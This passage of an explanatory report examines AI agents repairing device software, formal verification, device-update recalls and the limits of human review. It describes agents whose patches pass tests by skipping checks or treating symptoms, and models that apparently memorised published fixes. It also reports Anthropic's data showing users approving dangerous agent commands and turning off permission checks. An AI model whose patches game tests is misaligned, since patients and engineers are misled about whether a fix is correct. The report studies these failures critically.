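| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | Left a function early and skipped later processing |
| Treated the symptom, not the cause | 38 | Enlarged a block of memory instead of correcting the calculation that overran it |
| Left the protection incomplete | 28 | Limited the size of a request, but set the limit too high |
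| Misused a function or data type | 15 | Relied on a length that an attacker could set |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 | Allowed some risky look-ups instead of disabling them all |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | A reasonable but imperfect fix |

The danger of a faulty patch depends partly on the type of error. An incomplete patch leaves part of the original problem in place, while a patch that changes normal behaviour can cause new harm. If the best agents' errors followed the overall pattern, roughly 8 of every 100 of their passing patches would change or break something that had worked.

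Team Atlanta had an AI agent choose among patches written by several other agents. Its choice was usually at least as good as the best single agent's work, and about three candidates were enough. But selection cannot help when all the candidates share the same mistake.

*SecProbe* (2026), which evaluated coding agents on 353 security tasks, found fewer bad patches. Experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. But they reviewed only the patches on which two AI judges disagreed sharply, so their count would exclude any error that both judges missed.

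Agents have the most trouble when a crash happens far from its cause. The system in *Prism* (2026) fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the DARPA competition (84%). It fixed 13 of the 21 (62%) that had to be repaired outside the functions in the stack trace.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) consists entirely of defects of this harder type, with 213 tasks in C and C++, the languages of much embedded software. The researchers moved old defects into newer code and altered the surrounding code so that agents could not simply reproduce a published fix. The top three of 11 agents stopped the original crash more than 97% of the time. Their pass rates fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that could trigger the same defect, and to about half when they also checked that the program still handled normal inputs correctly. On 67 of the tasks, all 11 agents failed.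 Agents should do better on an average defect, since the researchers deliberately chose hard ones. Even so, the fall from 97% to about half shows that stopping the original crash is weak evidence that a fix is correct.

The researchers had good reason to disguise the defects, because on an earlier benchmark of public defects, about a quarter of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' published fixes. This suggests that the models had memorised some of those fixes. A manufacturer's private code has no published fixes to memorise, so scores on public code may overstate how well an agent would repair a pump's software.

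In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) had one agent write patches for 101 publicly known vulnerabilities and another attack the patches. In 41 cases, the attacker found another way to exploit the flaw after the patch had blocked the first attack. Some of these may have been close variants of the first attack. The main runs also used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have left fewer gaps. An agent working in a single pass blocked 78% of hidden test attacks, at an average cost of $0.45 per vulnerability. When the patching agent had to respond to each new attack, it blocked 85%, at an average cost of $2.09.

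Human-written fixes are imperfect too. In the same study, Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. One of these fixes was meant to stop a library from writing files outside a chosen folder. It compared the beginnings of folder names, so it accepted a folder called "target_EVIL" as part of "target". Developers corrected this more than nine years later.

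### A 5% figure with no sample behind it

Bagar, Khanda and Naqvi (2025), in *Self-Healing Software Systems*, report a much lower rate. Their prototype detects a failed test or build, gets a patch from a language model, tests it, and either installs it or alerts a developer. They write that 5% of its patches introduced subtle regressions, breaking something that had worked.

That sentence appears in a discussion of ethics and cites the paper's results section, which contains no such figure. Bagar and colleagues do not say how many patches they tested or how they found regressions that the prototype's own tests had missed. The number of patches matters because one regression in 20 patches would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%, while 50 in 1,000 would narrow the range to roughly 4–6%.

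Any overall fix rate also depends on the mix of simple and complex bugs. The researchers inserted simple faults, such as missing checks for empty values, into JavaScript and TypeScript programs. The prototype fixed 85–90% of simple, localised bugs but only 40–50% of complex ones. The 5% figure should not influence a decision about a safety-critical device.

### Accepting a repair by proof

Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether any input could make a program break a stated rule, whereas a test tries one input at a time. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for repairing vulnerabilities, lists tools that accept a patch only after checking it in this way. ESBMC, which a research group first presented in 2009 for C programs in embedded systems, can do this checking. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe its history and methods in *ESBMC*. Cordeiro is the tool's lead developer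 and co-founded a related company, as the survey discloses.

ESBMC's basic method is bounded model checking. An engineer first states a property, such as "the pump never delivers more than 15 units in four hours". The checker follows the program for a fixed number of steps, k, and translates all its possible behaviour into one formula:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬P(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sₖ))

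Here s₀ to sₖ are the successive states of the program, I describes the permitted starting states, T describes one step and P is the property. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula describes a run that starts in a permitted state, follows the program and violates P within k steps. A program called a solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds are a counterexample, which is a specific run in which the program fails.

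For the bad dose-limit patch, the solver could return a sequence in which the device delivers 5 units, has its battery changed, and then receives a request for 12 units. No engineer would have to think of testing a large dose after a battery change. The repair tool could then give that sequence to the language model to generate another patch. The tool would accept a patch only when the solver proved that no counterexample existed within k steps.

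But the proof covers only the stated property. If the engineer had required only that the pump never compare an empty total with the limit, the bad patch would have passed, because it skips the comparison. The checker also cannot determine whether 15 units is a safe limit for a particular patient.

The search is also limited to k steps. If each step is one dose request and k is 50, it does not cover the fifty-first request. A shallow search could easily have missed a fault that builds up slowly, like the one that stopped Baxter's pumps in 2021.

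A technique called k-induction can sometimes remove the depth limit. The checker first shows that the property holds for the first k steps. It then shows that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it must hold at the next step. Together, the two results prove the property for runs of any length. The second part can fail even for a correct program, leaving only the bounded result. Both methods rely on a mathematical model of the program and its inputs, which may leave out a worn motor or a blocked tube.

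### What changes on a device

None of the audits above measured patches to medical-device firmware or industrial-controller programs, so they provide no error rate for either. The DARPA competition came close, with projects that included FreeRTOS, an operating system for small embedded devices, and lwIP, networking software for similar devices. The organisers did not score either one because they lacked the programs needed to test them automatically. Two medical-imaging projects, dcm4che and Dicoogle, were in the scored set but had no planted defects.

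The agents in these studies also had the source code, the readable form in which programmers write software. Hospitals and plants often receive only the compiled version, which is much harder to understand and change. This is one reason new code usually has to come from the manufacturer. An earlier DARPA competition, held from 2014 to 2016, used compiled programs, but they ran on a special operating system unlike those in ordinary devices.

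A device's software must also respond on time. A controller that calculates the right valve position too late may be as dangerous as one that calculates the wrong position, and a patch that adds a slow check could make a watchdog restart the device. Ordinary tests compare a program's output with the expected answer and may not measure the delay. Dantas and colleagues describe a way for ESBMC to check timing rules, but engineers still have to supply realistic timings for the device's processor.

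A patch that stops a crash can make a device more dangerous. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one agent patched mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, by adding a check where the program crashed. The mistake was elsewhere, so for some inputs the patched program continued with the wrong data and gave no error. In a pump, a crash may trigger the alarm and the safe state. A patch that removes the crash but leaves the wrong value could keep the pump running on a bad dose calculation with no alarm. Patches that stop a crash without fixing its cause may therefore be a greater hazard on devices than their share of the errors in the Team Atlanta table suggests.

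Fixing some device faults also requires specialist knowledge. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the DARPA defects, agents wrote wrong patches to code for an industrial camera protocol because they did not understand how the project handled the cameras' standard memory addresses. An agent repairing a pump would need to know how the drug, the tubing and the patient's body affect which response is safe.

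Realistic tests are also harder to obtain for devices. Open-source projects often have many tests and can easily run them thousands of times. A device maker also has to test how the software behaves with moving parts, failing sensors and a patient or chemical process that responds over hours. Simulated hospital equipment can reproduce some of these conditions, but engineers still have to choose which combinations to try, such as a large dose requested just after a battery change.

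## What harm have faulty updates and automatic protections caused?

Researchers tested patches written by software on open-source programs, where a bad patch hurts nobody. The record of harm from devices in use mostly reflects an older practice, in which people write and release the changes and engineers choose the automatic responses in advance. In the US, much of that record consists of recalls, in which manufacturers often correct devices that stay in use. The FDA's most serious recall category, Class I, covers products that may cause serious injury or death.

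### A pacemaker whose safe state leads to surgery

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode. The FDA warned in *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (December 2024) that a manufacturing fault in some batteries could leave the pacemaker short of power and put it in this mode permanently. A pacemaker in Safety Mode has limited functions and may fail to regulate some patients' hearts properly, so a surgeon has to replace it.

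The pacemaker switches to Safety Mode without anyone's approval. According to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*, this mode is meant for critical failures and starts when the device needs three power-on resets within 48 hours. The faulty batteries could cause these resets because they had high impedance (internal resistance). When a device draws a current I from a battery with resistance R, the voltage it receives drops by I × R. Radio communication needs extra current, so a battery that can still power pacing may not supply enough voltage while the pacemaker is sending data.

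Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures* reported that most of the switches happened at follow-up visits, while staff were reading data from the implant, so check-ups could set off the failure they were meant to detect. Two patients who depended on their pacemakers died after the switch.

In August 2025 Boston Scientific released the firmware Brady SMR5 to stop pacemakers from entering Safety Mode in patients' daily lives. The firmware tested the battery and turned off the pacemaker's wireless link if impedance passed a threshold. The company decided on the change and clinics installed it, but the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction* does not describe what testing or review was done beforehand.

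SMR5 had faults of its own. The wireless link did not always turn off completely. A nearby magnet could also make the pacemaker misread its battery test and turn off the link when it should have stayed on. Boston Scientific's investigation found a third fault that could leave the battery reading stuck, though nobody had reported this in a patient. The company told customers about unintended behaviours in September 2025 and released a correction, SMR6, in March 2026. When a clinician reads one of these pacemakers with an updated programmer, the programmer installs SMR6.

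Losing the wireless link matters because clinicians can identify Safety Mode only at a visit or through remote monitoring. With SMR6, a remotely monitored pacemaker that has turned off its link because of its battery no longer sends a specific alert that monitoring has stopped. Instead, the patient appears on a list of unmonitored patients after 14 days.

SMR5 also introduced a battery test that could trigger a fault warning, and the FDA says this warning may be too sensitive. Surgeons acting on it could remove pacemakers too early. Boston Scientific therefore offers individual advice whenever the warning appears, so a person can assess the automatic diagnosis before an operation. The company is working on another update to improve the test. Reading the implant with a wand in the clinic can still set off Safety Mode in some patients.

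The recalls cover more than a million pacemakers. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries. The FDA does not divide these totals between the battery fault, Safety Mode and the SMR5 update, so they do not measure the harm done by the update. Two deaths and more than 800 injuries had been reported before SMR5 existed.

### A phone app that drained insulin pumps

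In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the iPhone app for its t:slim X2 insulin pump. The app shows information from the pump and gives the user limited control of it. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that the new version could crash and be automatically relaunched by the phone's operating system, over and over, and that the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery. A pump that shuts down stops delivering insulin, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition.

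Tandem decided to release the app. The recall notices do not say how the company tested it, but a test of the app alone could easily have missed the danger, because the harm appeared in a different device. Relaunching a crashed program is about the simplest repair on any fixed menu, and the app did restart every time. But the phone relaunched it without taking the other device's battery level into account.

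The recall covered 85,863 copies of the app in the US. The FDA listed 224 reported injuries and no deaths by 15 April 2024. Four months later, Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events and two hospitalisations. It counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention, which may explain the lower total.

Correcting the app took several attempts. Tandem released version 2.7.1 in March, but some users' batteries continued to drain. In August the company advised users to charge their pumps for 10 to 15 minutes every day and carry back-up supplies, and later that month it released version 2.8.2. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024), Tandem wrote to customers again on 9 October, telling them to delete the app, reinstall it and pair it with the pump again. Users who had installed every update promptly might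 still have had the problem almost eight months after the faulty release.

### A breathing machine with an unreported correction

The Luna G3, made by the Chinese company BMC Medical, supplies pressurised air through the night to treat sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy describes a defect in one firmware version that made the machine display an error and shut down when high pressure, rapid breathing and high peak airflow occurred together. Testing each condition separately would not have exposed the defect.

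BMC corrected the firmware and, between October and December 2024, upgraded machines at the warehouse of its US importer, React Health. The correction seems to have been sound, but BMC did not tell customers or report it to the FDA, which requires a report within 10 working days of starting such a correction. An FDA inspector visited React Health in December 2025. In May 2026 the FDA's warning letter, *BMC Medical Co., Ltd* (2026), said BMC had still not filed the report.

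The FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026) carries the company's eventual announcement. BMC reported the correction in July 2026, and the FDA classified it as Class I the following month. BMC discovered only after reporting the correction that up to 196 machines might have missed the upgrade. Those machines could have been running the defective firmware in patients' homes for well over a year.

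The recall covers 20,160 machines, but fewer patients were probably at risk, since BMC upgraded most of the machines before they left the warehouse. The harm is harder to judge because BMC said it had received no complaints or reports of serious harm from the defect, but complaints about these machines went to React Health, which handled them badly. The FDA's warning letter to the importer, *3B Medical, Inc. dba Reach Health, Inc* (2026), says that staff had cancelled seven of the 11 complaint records the agency reviewed, although all seven met the company's own definition of a complaint. Over 15 months, staff had also cancelled complaints that alleged shutdowns.

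In one complaint that stayed on file, from January 2025, a patient reported that her Luna G3 shut off in the middle of the night and left her choking. React Health had no record of asking whether she needed medical treatment, and it did not file an injury report. The letter does not identify the firmware on her machine, so a different fault may have been responsible. Because complaints were handled this way, BMC's report of "no complaints" is poor evidence that nobody was hurt.

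### An ultrasound probe that needed a phone signal

Philips's Lumify is a portable ultrasound probe that plugs into a phone or tablet. Its app requires users to register the probe. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026) reports that the app could fail to recognise a registered probe and demand registration again, without warning, just as someone was about to use it. The user could not scan until they had registered the probe again. This required Wi-Fi or a mobile signal, and crews in ambulances and aircraft sometimes had neither.

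The alert gives "a software issue" as the cause but does not say whether a particular update introduced it. The app blocked scans automatically, without a person deciding to do so. By 29 September 2026, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths. The alert also covers a second problem, in which the probe's cable connection could drop during use, and does not say how many of the injuries or deaths involved each problem. Recall Atlas' *Philips Ultrasound, LLC recalls Philips Lumify Diagnostic Ultrasound System* (2026), an automatic copy of the FDA's record, lists a Class I recall with worldwide distribution but does not give the number of units.

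Philips learned of the problem from user reports and recommended new instructions for use. Philips could instruct crews to check the probe's registration before leaving base, but instructions cannot help if the app loses the registration on the way to a patient. Letting people scan first and register later would probably be safer for emergency equipment, unless registration prevents some danger that the alert does not mention.

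Philips had already faced a different problem with software it did not control. In a 2025 safety notice, it warned that live imaging failed on Apple devices with a USB-C connector running iOS 18. A hospital could therefore disable an ultrasound scanner by updating a tablet, and the person installing the update might not think of the tablet as part of a medical device. Baxter addressed the same kind of risk by asking customers to call before patching the servers behind its infusion pumps.

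### CrowdStrike's update to office computers

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective content update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft later estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million computers. These were mostly general-purpose computers, so the case is only a comparison, but hospitals depend on such machines too. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that morning that the outage was having varying effects on hospitals and health systems across the country.

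A bug in CrowdStrike's software for checking new content let the faulty file through, making this one of the few known cases in which an automatic check passed a bad change. The company quickly found the defect and released a fix, but many of the crashed computers could not run long enough to download it, so staff had to repair them one at a time. A device has the same weakness if it can receive repairs only through the software that needs repair.

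### A reactor that shut down after an office update

In March 2008, a reactor unit at the Hatch nuclear power plant in Georgia went into a 48-hour emergency shutdown after an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the plant's business network (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*). The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems.

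The update was supposed to synchronise data between the two systems. According to the article Garabito quotes in *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*, the computer reset the data on the control system when it restarted, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the reactor's fuel.

The engineer's change to an office computer affected a reactor. Anyone reviewing the update needed to know that the two networks were connected, and the update's code might not have shown this.

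The safety systems falsely detected a loss of cooling water, but treating missing data as a danger is a sensible policy for a reactor. The needless shutdown stopped electricity generation for two days, while ignoring a real loss of cooling water could have been catastrophic.

The case is old, and more recent ones are harder to document because most industrial operators have no equivalent of the FDA's public list of recalls. The case shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in plants today.

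### Three causes, often in the same case

These cases involve three kinds of fault. In some, the new software was defective. In others, the software was sound, but people installed it badly or failed to tell those who needed to know. In the rest, an automatic protection responded wrongly to the situation and created a new danger. Most of the cases involve more than one kind of fault.

| Case | Faulty software | Poor release | Misjudged automatic response |
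|---|---|---|---|
| Accolade pacemakers | SMR5 did not always turn off the wireless link | None identified | Safety Mode treated brief power losses as a critical failure; magnets misled the battery test |
| Tandem app | Version 2.7 kept crashing | Users learned seven weeks after version 2.8.2 that they had to reinstall it | The phone kept relaunching the app |
| Luna G3 | The original firmware shut the machine down | The correction may have missed 196 machines, and BMC did not announce it | Possibly the shutdown itself |
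| Lumify | An unspecified software fault | None identified | The app blocked probes that users had already registered |
| CrowdStrike | The content update was defective | The automatic check passed a bad file | None identified |
| Hatch | None identified | A restart disturbed the control system of a running reactor | Safety systems read missing data as low water |

Each cause needs a different remedy. More careful code review might have caught the errors in SMR5, but it could not have found the 196 Luna machines, because the corrected code was fine. Finding those machines required an accurate list of serial numbers and someone to check it against the upgrade records. Releasing an update to a few devices first can expose some bad changes before they spread, but it would not have changed the rule that put Accolade pacemakers into Safety Mode.

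A flawed protection is especially hard to fix because removing it restores the danger it was meant to prevent. Boston Scientific kept Safety Mode and added a battery test to try to stop weak batteries from triggering it. The test was also faulty, and the company then had to correct it.

### Which cases had human review?

The lack of a human decision-maker does not explain most of these failures. Boston Scientific, Tandem and BMC each decided to release their software and were responsible for validating it. An engineer installed the Hatch update. CrowdStrike's bad file passed an automatic check, but people had designed both the check and the release process. None of the faulty changes is known to have come from a system that writes its own repairs.

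It is less clear how closely anyone examined the changes. The recall notices describe what went wrong in the device but include very little about who reviewed the software, what they saw or how much time they had. A thorough reviewer may have missed the defect in Tandem's app, or nobody may have tested the app with a pump for long enough to see the battery drain. Both would be failures despite human involvement, but only the first would provide much evidence about the limits of careful review.

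These cases also don't show that review is useless, because the recall database records only the bad changes that got through. If a reviewer at Tandem had stopped five dangerous versions before version 2.7, the database would contain no trace of them, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of bad changes reviewers catch.

The pacemakers switched to Safety Mode automatically, without anyone approving each switch. Asking for approval would make little sense when a pacemaker is losing power and its patient may be about to faint. As with a plant's emergency shutdown, engineers made the decision in advance, when they chose three resets in 48 hours as the trigger and made the switch permanent. Anyone reviewing that rule would have had to consider what else could cause three resets, and whether a patient could live safely with a pacemaker that stayed in Safety Mode.

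### What recall counts can and cannot measure

In its guidance on software validation, the FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. It attributed 242 (7.7%) to software failures, and traced 192 of those (79%) to defects introduced by changes made after the software's first release. These figures are decades old, from a time when devices contained less software and patients did not control their pumps with phones. The FDA still assigns a cause to each recall, and it listed the cause of the Tandem app recall as "Software Design Change".

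The 79% figure does not establish that changing software is more dangerous than leaving it alone, because a device has one first release and may have many updates. Suppose the first version has a 5% chance of causing a recall, and each of 20 later updates has a 1% chance. On average, the first version would cause 0.05 recalls and the updates would cause 20 × 0.01 = 0.20. Updates would then account for 80% of the recalls, even though each was one-fifth as likely to cause a recall as the first version.

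To calculate how often updates fail, one needs to know how many there were:

failure rate = harmful updates ÷ all updates released

Recall lists help count harmful updates, but they don't show how many updates manufacturers released in total. Twenty harmful updates would be a failure rate of 10% if manufacturers had released 200 updates, and 0.1% if they had released 20,000. Companies rarely announce that an update worked, so successful updates leave little public record.

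Tandem's recall does include the number of affected copies, which was 85,863. The 224 reported injuries amount to about one for every 380 copies, and the 107 confirmed events to about one for every 800. These figures describe how harmful one bad release was. They do not help estimate the chance that Tandem's next release will be bad, which would require knowing how many versions the company had released without trouble.

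Abbott's report on its pacemaker and defibrillator firmware is more useful because it includes the number of updates as well as the number of complications. A hospital can use the resulting complication rate when advising a patient, although another manufacturer's firmware could be safer or more dangerous.

The counts of harm are also unreliable. React Health cancelled complaints that should have counted, while the Accolade total combines injuries from a battery fault with any that the new firmware caused. The device count can also mislead, since most of the 20,160 Luna machines probably received the correction before a patient used them. Recalls of faulty updates also leave out people harmed because a needed update never reached their device. Comparing manual with automatic repair would require knowing, for both, how many repairs were attempted, how many devices received them, and what happened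 to patients over the same period.

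## How well do people catch a bad repair or update?

Recall records list the faulty changes that reached patients, but they don't show how many others reviewers stopped. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know in advance which proposals are wrong. Most experiments tested programmers and doctors, not device engineers. Participants caught between about one in seven and about nine in ten of the bad proposals, and one of the highest scores came from reviewers who also rejected most of the good ones.

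### Catch rate and false rejection rate

A review's catch rate is the share of harmful changes it stops, and its false rejection rate is the share of good changes it stops.

catch rate = harmful changes rejected ÷ all harmful changes reviewed

false rejection rate = good changes rejected ÷ all good changes reviewed

A reviewer who rejects every change has a catch rate and a false rejection rate of 100%, and for one who approves every change, both rates are 0%. Deciding by coin toss would make both about 50%. Reviewers show that they can tell good changes from bad only when their catch rate is higher than their false rejection rate.

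Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 proposed repairs, 50 of which are harmful, and catches 80% of the harmful ones but wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The engineer stops 40 harmful repairs and misses 10, but also rejects 95 good ones, so about 70% of the rejected repairs were good.

Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) asked 72 Master's students to judge 34 patches that older automated repair tools had written for seven security flaws in Java programs. The students caught 89% of the wrong patches, but they also rejected 76% of the correct ones. They then had to adopt one patch for each flaw, and where a correct patch was available, they picked one only about half the time.

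Most of these students had no experience of finding vulnerabilities, and engineers who know a device's software should do better. But experts can also reject good patches. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) describes a patch that three repair tools each produced for the same bug. Outside experts judged it wrong, but after discussing it by email, researchers behind two of the tools agreed that it was correct. A measured catch rate is therefore accurate only if someone has correctly decided which changes are bad.

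### Programmers reviewing code

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed small Java and Python programs in which researchers had planted defects. Working alone, developers found a median of 50% of the defects. The median was also 50% for developers who started from a GPT-4 review, which had already found 42% of the defects on average. These developers mostly commented on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and found few of the planted defects it had missed.

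Some of the planted defects involved only style or documentation and would rarely hurt a patient, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about dangerous errors in a pump. The narrowing of attention is more likely to carry over. An AI review and a human review are not independent checks if the engineer reads the AI's comments first, though a manufacturer might count them as such.

Better information can help people choose a correct patch. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), 28 programmers had 20 minutes to pick a correct patch from a list of 7 to 33 patches that had all passed the tests. When they inspected the patches by hand, 20 of the 28 succeeded. When a tool showed them the values of the program's variables under each patch, all 28 succeeded, and the average time fell from 11.75 minutes to 7.51. But every list contained a correct patch, so the experiment did not test whether people would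 reject every patch if all of them were wrong. An engineer with a broken device may face such a list.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code changes their behaviour, but not always usefully. For *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at the more complex code when it had this label, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough review. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found.

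Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether reviewers were prejudiced about who wrote a patch. They analysed the choices of 93 people, including 14 professionals, between pairs of working patches written by AI. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participants that a human had written one of the patches. Most ignored this, but some switched to the "human" patch. Papotti and colleagues similarly found that some students abandoned a correct patch for a wrong one when told that a patch came from a specialised security tool. A manufacturer could avoid both effects by hiding the source of a patch until the reviewer has decided, as METR did with its maintainers.

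### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about process plants and aircraft, explained why people make a poor back-up for machines. She argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to step in when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than routine work, but skills fade without practice. After a long spell of watching a computer control a process, an operator who once controlled it smoothly may overcorrect and make it swing back and forth.

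The operator also lacks an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge wrote that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm may have to act before gaining that understanding.

Constant monitoring is unreliable. In experiments, even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, nobody can check those decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

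Self-repairing devices could put engineers in the same position. If software deals with every frozen program and failed sensor, engineers will see only the faults it could not diagnose. They will also have lost the ordinary repairs from which they used to learn how the device fails. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. Cobbaert similarly warns in the RAPS handbook on medical software that automation can erode skills and may require more highly skilled users than the manual work did.

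Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies, and much of it concerns people who must act within seconds or minutes. A reviewer with two days to examine a patch can run tests and consult colleagues, so the task is far from impossible, but the extra time will not restore skills the reviewer has lost.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. It can affect people with all the skill they need. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

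| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, experience more than doubled the share of correct ratings, but even the most experienced group gave incorrect ratings more than half the time. People could come to trust a repair tool in the same way if its first hundred patches all worked.

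More recent results are less bleak. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 correct ones.

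When only the doctor was right, doctors kept their correct answer despite the AI's advice in 31 of 48 cases, a catch rate of 65%. When only the AI was right, doctors did not take its advice in 61 of 171 cases, a false rejection rate of 36%.

Doctors caught the AI's wrong answers much more often when none of its sources seemed to support them. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder.

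This is a concern for patch reviewers because a coding agent can supply a fluent explanation with every patch. Iannone and colleagues found that reviewers favoured patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw. This preference is sensible when the explanation is true, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong patch could mislead an engineer much as the sources misled the doctors.

Training and suspicion do not always stop people from being misled by bad recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors did significantly worse than those who received sound ones. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants reported less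 trust in the incorrect recommendations but accepted half of them.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examining tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This rate cannot be compared with the 35% of cases in which Chanda's doctors gave up a correct answer, because the 560 include all the assessments in which the AI was right. The AI's advice led the experts to correct 29 mistakes, fewer than it caused. Time pressure did not make them give way to wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

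Device engineers can run a patch on a test pump and measure what comes out, while a doctor reading a written case in these studies has only the case and the advice. Being able to test the patch should weaken automation bias, provided that the engineer runs the test before accepting the explanation.

### Approval fatigue

People who approve many requests can stop reading them. Some of the best data on this come from Claude Code, which asks its user for permission before running certain commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were safe.

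Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which it replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers and the automatic check had both reviewed every command, their combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

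Anthropic makes the product and published the results to justify replacing manual approval with the automatic check. It does not report how often the check blocks harmless commands, so the comparison between the two is incomplete. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs. But low stakes alone do not easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within a session, since the stakes did not change.

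Users also turn off approval requests when they find them annoying. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but they are evidently reading the plans.

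This kind of fatigue is unlikely in a manufacturer's engineer who reviews a few patches a month, but a hospital technician who approves updates for thousands of devices is in much the same position as the testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and a change to a working pump is high-stakes.

### How often people get maintenance wrong

Automation should be compared with the people who maintain devices now, who also make mistakes. In 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The warehouse upgrade of the Luna G3 breathing machines may have missed up to about 1% of the recalled machines.

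Such cases do not give a general error rate. Safety analysts often use estimates instead, such as those in HEART, a method for predicting human error that Williams published in 1986. The estimated chance of error is about 3 in 1,000 when a person restores a system to its original state by following procedures, with some checking. It rises to 26 in 100 when the person has a single attempt and no procedures or supervision.

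HEART then multiplies these estimates to account for bad conditions. A shortage of time can multiply the chance of error by up to 11, and an unfamiliar situation by up to 17. At the maximum for unfamiliarity, the error rate for a repair with procedures rises from 0.003 to 0.051, or about one in 20. This fits Bainbridge's argument, since automating the routine repairs makes the remaining ones less familiar. However, these figures are planning estimates for broad types of task and were not measured on pump technicians.

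They also describe mistakes in carrying out a known repair. Software is well suited to that work because it can check every serial number and follow the same procedure at any hour. But both people and software fail much more often than 3 times in 1,000 when deciding whether a newly written patch is correct.

### What a person may know

The case for human review rests mainly on people knowing things the software is never told. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, although procedures and automation would rarely work without people adapting them to the circumstances.

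Medical staff don't need to read code to know about risks that a programmer might miss even after reading every line. A doctor may know that a patient would faint within seconds if a pacemaker paused. A nurse may know that a ward uses a pump differently from how the manual describes. Ambulance crews could have warned Philips not to make its ultrasound app depend on a phone signal.

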